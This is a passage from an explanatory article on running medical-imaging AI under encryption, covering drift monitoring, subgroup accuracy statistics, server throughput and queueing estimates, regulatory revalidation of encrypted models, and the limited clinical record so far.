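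A model's performance can drift over time as the patients, the equipment or the disease changes. The simplest warning sign is a change in the share of scans it flags, which a hospital can count without sending any images. If a department takes 1,400 chest X-rays a week and the model usually flags 10%, the expected number is 140, with a standard deviation of about 11. A week with 182 flagged X-rays (13%) is almost four standard deviations above normal and deserves attention. A clinic that takes 100 X-rays a week would expect 10 flags, with a standard deviation of 3, so it could easily reach 13% by chance.

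A flu season and a faulty detector can both raise the number of suspected pneumonias, so the count alone doesn't show what caused a change. A radiologist at the hospital could read a random sample of X-rays each week to tell the two causes apart. The count can also stay the same while errors increase, if extra false alarms replace the cases that the model misses.

Checking whether a model misses more disease in some patient groups than in others requires combining its results with the patients' details and final diagnoses. The hospital has all three, but it may have too few cases in some groups. If the model detects 9 of 10 cancers in a group, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. If it detects 90 of 100, the interval runs from 82% to 95%.

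Hospitals could pool their counts to get larger numbers. Each would encrypt its totals, the operator would add them up, and the hospitals would jointly decrypt only the sum. An exact scheme such as BFV suits this better than CKKS because the hospitals share the decrypted sum. The sum for a very small group can still identify someone.

In the Radiological Society of North America article *Medical Imaging AI Opens a Pandora’s Box of Privacy-Related Risks*, the computer scientist Li Xiong argues that privacy protection has to preserve diagnostic reliability for subtle findings, rare conditions and underrepresented populations. Counts from one hospital are also least informative in these cases.

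When a doctor finds a cancer that the software missed, the hospital can re-encrypt the old scan and send it to the same version of the model. With suitable settings, the new score should be almost identical to the old one. A clearly different score would point to a fault in the service, such as the wrong model version, while a nearly identical score would mean that the network itself failed to recognise the cancer.

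To find out why a diagnosis was wrong, engineers will usually need to see the image. They may want to cover parts of it, compare it with similar training images or examine the values inside the network. The hospital could run some of these tests through the encrypted service, but each one takes time and the engineers would have to guess what to try. The EU deadline for reporting a serious incident is 15 days or less, so the contract should specify in advance who can release the image, to whom and for how long.

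The logs also have to be kept longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum, because a cancer missed at screening may come to light only two or three years later. The operator should keep old model versions at least that long, and the hospital should keep the original scans and results.

An ordinary cloud service may be able to use its customers' images to improve the model, if its contracts allow it. An encrypted service can't, unless hospitals disclose a sample. A department that takes 200 chest X-rays a day could disclose a random 1%, or about 730 a year, and keep the rest secret. Such a sample would contain few examples of any rare disease, so the hospital would have to add images the model is known to have misread. If it includes only patients who consent, the sample may also not represent the patients the model serves.

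In federated learning, the hospitals train the model on their own computers and send only the changes to its weights. The RSNA article warns that attackers can sometimes reconstruct training data from those changes. The new version of the model needs testing before it replaces the old one. Running both on every patient for a while is a good test, but it doubles the encrypted computing.

### How many X-rays one server can handle

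The timings from Kim and colleagues and from Soin and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the equipment a hospital would need. The table is for the department with 200 chest X-rays a day, assuming the machines run continuously.

| | CKKS with compression | Two-party computation |
|---|---|---|
| Time per X-ray | 76.9 seconds | 15 minutes |
| X-rays per day on one server or pair of machines | About 1,120 | 96 |
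| Data moved per day at that rate | Not reported | About 5.8 TB |
| Computing time for 200 X-rays | 4.3 hours | 50 hours |
| Machines needed for 40 X-rays in one hour | 1 server | 10 pairs |

One CKKS server could handle the daily total of five such departments. Two-party computation would need three pairs of machines for one department, and the network might be a bigger problem than the computers. A 1-gigabit-per-second line can carry 10.8 terabytes a day in each direction, enough for 180 X-rays if most of the data flows one way.

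Daily totals are too optimistic, because X-rays don't arrive evenly. If 40 arrive at random times in the busiest hour, the CKKS server is busy 85% of the time. When every job takes equally long, the average wait in a steady queue is

wait = time per job × load / (2 × (1 − load)),

which gives 76.9 × 0.85 / (2 × 0.15), or a little under four minutes. With 20 X-rays an hour, the load is 43% and the average wait falls to about half a minute. In the same busy hour, two-party computation would have to move 2.4 terabytes, which takes a connection of more than 5 gigabits per second.

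**Emergencies.** An encrypted warning of a collapsed lung could still be useful after 77 seconds, since a radiologist may not open the image for several minutes. If urgent X-rays go to the front of the queue, a single urgent X-ray waits at most 77 seconds for the current job to finish. Its result is then ready within about two and a half minutes of joining the queue, plus time for encryption and transfer. With the same queue priority, two-party computation would take between 15 and 30 minutes, which is too long for an emergency.

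Reports on routine X-rays usually take hours or days, so either method is fast enough for one patient if the hospital is willing to pay for the machines and data traffic. ResNet20 took 0.46 seconds on a newer graphics processor, and at that speed computing time would hardly matter.

**Screening.** Women often wait days or weeks for a mammogram result, so screening has the loosest deadline, but the images are much larger. A screening examination usually has four images. If each has 12 million pixels, together they have about 730 times as many pixels as one of the shrunken chest X-rays. If the running time grows in proportion, the CKKS server would take almost 16 hours per woman. The newer graphics processor would take less than six minutes per woman, so 10,000 women would take 39 days.

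Those estimates assume compression by the same factor of 8, which would be risky for mammograms. Each point of the compressed grid would cover more than half a millimetre, and some early cancers show up only as specks of calcium smaller than that.

### When encryption changes the product

Approval for an ordinary network may not cover the encrypted version. In the US, a change to an approved device generally needs a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In the EU, the organisation that certified the device must assess significant changes.

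Kim and colleagues' system would almost certainly need new validation, because encrypting the images and changing the network both affected accuracy. The encoder on the hospital's computer also affects the diagnosis, so the maker would have to test it as part of the product and control which version each hospital runs.

Two-party computation changes the network less, but the maker would still have to show that converting it to fixed-point numbers doesn't change the results. Confidential computing leaves the network the same, so testing the new hardware and software might be enough. With any of these methods, the maker would also have to test how the service handles lost connections, wrong keys and delayed results.

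The maker should compare the two versions image by image at the cut-off the hospital will use. If no result changes in *n* representative images, the true rate of changes is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. In the pneumonia benchmark, encryption changed none of 624 results, which puts the rate below about 0.5%. In a screening programme with 10,000 women, that limit would still allow up to 48 changed results.

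The most dangerous changes turn a detected cancer into a normal result, so the test must include enough cancers. Showing that fewer than 1% of detected cancers would be lost requires testing about 300 of them, with none lost. At 6 cancers per 1,000 women, finding that many would take at least 50,000 screening examinations, although a maker could use archived cases. Running the 300 examinations under encryption would take over six months on the slower server in the example above and just over a day on the graphics processor.

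An update may also affect which law applies. AI systems already on the market when the AI Act's high-risk duties begin are generally exempt from them until their design changes significantly. A maker that converts an older product to encrypted inference after August 2028 could therefore bring it under the Act.

### The clinical record so far

As of early December 2026, no public record shows that a regulator has authorised a diagnostic imaging service based on homomorphic encryption or two-party computation. There is also no published account of routine use or of a prospective trial, in which researchers follow new patients as they arrive. A vendor could be using such a method without announcing it, because the FDA's public list of AI devices doesn't describe how each product protects data during analysis.

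The experiments come from an earlier stage of development. Soin and colleagues tested their system on old, carefully selected X-rays and leave prospective use in clinics to later research. Kim and colleagues used public datasets and say their method has potential for practical use. The kidney network from Asan Medical Center also appears to have been tested only on existing images. The RSNA article, published in May 2026, still lists encryption among the approaches researchers have proposed.

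Confidential computing has come closest to routine use, in the trial on pathology slides at Singapore General Hospital. The published accounts of that trial include no accuracy figures.

A hospital could already test diagnosis from encrypted chest X-rays prospectively by running the encrypted service alongside its usual one, without letting the results affect care. At 200 X-rays a day, a single CKKS server would need 4.3 hours of computing daily, and two months would produce 12,000 comparisons. If encryption changed none of those results, the true rate of changes would probably be below 1 in 4,000.
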